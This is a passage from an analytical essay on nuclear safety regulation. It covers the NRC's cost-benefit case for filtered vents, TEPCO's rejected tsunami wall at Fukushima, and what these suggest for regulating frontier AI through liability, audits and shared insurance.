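The choice of $2,000 per person-rem hardly affects the outcome. That figure was based on valuing a life at about $3 million, less than a third of what other American agencies use. But even at $10,000 per person-rem, the filter's total benefit would be only about $2.6 million.

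The chance of an accident matters much more. By 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and five of them had melted down, in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, or 17 times the staff's best estimate. The comparison is harsh on the American plants, since Chernobyl had a very different design and owners made many improvements after 1979. When the staff tested a risk ten times their best estimate, the stronger vent passed with a net benefit of $5.7 million, but the filtered vent still fell $2.7 million short. The filtered vent passed, by $353,000, only when the staff also doubled the value of a person-rem.

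That result overstates the case for the filter, because an owner could buy the stronger vent without it. The filter adds $14.1 million to the cost and $562,000 to the benefit, or $25 of cost for each extra dollar of benefit. If the assumed risk is ten times higher and the dollar value placed on avoiding radiation exposure is doubled, the filter adds $7.1 million of benefit, about half of what it costs. The stronger vent alone was the better purchase in every row of the staff's summary tables.

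The filter would be worth more if an accident released more radioactive material. The staff simulated an accident in which water inside the plant trapped little of that material, and the simulation showed $33 billion of damage outside the plant. Avoiding that damage alone would be worth $11.6 million per reactor, but some critics thought the filter would cost $30 million to $45 million.

The staff recommended the filters anyway. For all 31 reactors, the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* put the cost at $520 million to $670 million and the measurable benefit at $42 million to $87 million. Benefits that the staff couldn't price would have to be worth as much as $630 million to make up the difference.

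The most important of these was defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several barriers in case one fails. A filter would also make evacuation less urgent and protect against mistakes in the estimates themselves. These advantages matter, especially since engineers know much less about how a reactor behaves once its fuel has melted. But the staff only ranked the options as highest, middle or lowest on each advantage, which isn't enough to show that the filters were worth another $630 million.

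### The commissioners' choice

Five commissioners appointed by the president make the final decision. In March 2013 they ordered the stronger vents and told the staff to spend up to four years developing a rule on filtering, the NRC announced. The rule could let owners reduce radioactive releases by a similar amount using equipment they already had, such as sprays and pools of water. The nuclear industry's trade association had proposed something like this in October 2012.

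The commissioners voted 4 to 1 against ordering filters immediately, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. The chairman, Allison Macfarlane, sided with the staff. Three of the others preferred the slower route of writing a rule. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 against asking for public comment on requiring filters, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who had campaigned for the filters. Japan, by contrast, made filtered vents a condition for restarting reactors of this kind, as Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015) points out.

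Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear said that the 2013 decision denied the public safety "in the interest of saving the nuclear industry some money", in a statement carried by Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013). The decision saved owners about $437 million by the staff's estimate. But it is weak evidence of capture, because the commissioners made the choice that the staff's own figures supported. They also ordered the stronger vents, even though these failed the test on the best estimate.

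### The wall that TEPCO didn't build

In 2008, three years before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, engineers at the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. They used a 2002 forecast by a government panel of earthquake experts, which said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. The reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and the plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of less than 6 metres.

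*The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit*, by CNIC, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, reports that the engineers proposed countermeasures in June and July 2008 and that Sakae Muto, a senior executive, rejected them. A government inquiry later reported that a sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen, or several hundred million dollars, and taken about four years. Muto doubted the forecast and decided to have a society of civil engineers study the method behind it first. The study was unfinished when the tsunami came. TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7-metre forecast on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

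It is doubtful that the wall would have worked. According to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, the country's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government wasn't liable for failing to order defences. The forecast assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, but the real one was magnitude 9.1 and released more than 20 times as much energy. The court thought it highly unlikely that a wall based on the forecast would have kept the water out.

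The wall could still have been a good investment in 2008. Suppose it cost ¥40 billion. TEPCO's shareholders later claimed more than ¥23 trillion for compensation, decontamination and decommissioning, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the forecast flood would have done that much damage, a wall that prevented it was worth building as long as the chance of the flood over the plant's remaining life was at least 1 in 575. The panel had put the chance of such an earthquake on any particular stretch of the trench at about 6% in 30 years. If only one in ten of those earthquakes would have flooded the plant, the chance of a flood was 1 in 167, more than three times the break-even chance.

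Cheaper protection might also have worked against the actual tsunami. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that watertight doors and similar measures could have kept water away from vital equipment, and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion. MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in June 2025, ruling that the tsunami forecasts were not "pressing data" that required immediate action. In March 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld the criminal acquittals of Muto and another executive, according to CNIC's *News Watch*.

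TEPCO itself is still paying compensation. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered it to pay about ¥90 million to 103 people affected by the evacuation, and again found the government not liable, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The company's owners are therefore bearing a cost that the managers who put off the spending have avoided. A manager who doesn't have to pay for the damage can more easily delay spending by asking for another study.

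The Japanese parliament's inquiry in 2012 called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulator. The regulator got its money from the state budget and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A regulator can evidently be captured without being funded by fees, and its independence may depend more on whom it answers to than on who pays it. TEPCO also belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which operators had set up after Chernobyl as an international body like INPO, but peer review didn't lead TEPCO to build the wall either.

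### Copying the nuclear model for AI

Several writers on AI want to borrow from nuclear regulation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because an accident in either could cause more damage than the usual means of compensation could cover. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews other proposals. Wasil would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below a set limit. Stein, Manheim and their colleagues suggest having private auditors check governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies test the models where safety matters most. Ortega looks to nuclear power and aviation for ways to report accidents and near misses.

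Wasil's proposal puts the burden of proof on the company, as the NRC does when it licenses a new plant. Once the plant is running, the backfit rule shifts much of that burden to the regulator. A similar rule for AI would make it hard to demand new safeguards for a model already on sale, because the chance of an AI disaster is even harder to estimate than the chance of a meltdown was for the NRC's staff.

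INPO would be harder to copy, because AI companies are less exposed to one another's accidents. A utility gains no customers from a meltdown in another state, but when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers could switch to Anthropic, which had released a new model that month. Utilities could also let competitors' engineers into their plants because they mostly bought their reactors from the same few manufacturers. AI developers guard their methods much more closely. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report.

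AI developers share some risk, since a disaster caused by one could lead to a ban or a licensing law for all. Legislators could increase that shared risk by making developers insure one another, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests and as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactors. If five developers had to split the cost of any accident equally, a $10 billion disaster at one would cost each of the others $2 billion. They would then have a good reason to pay for inspections of one another, though they would probably want inspectors from outside the industry.
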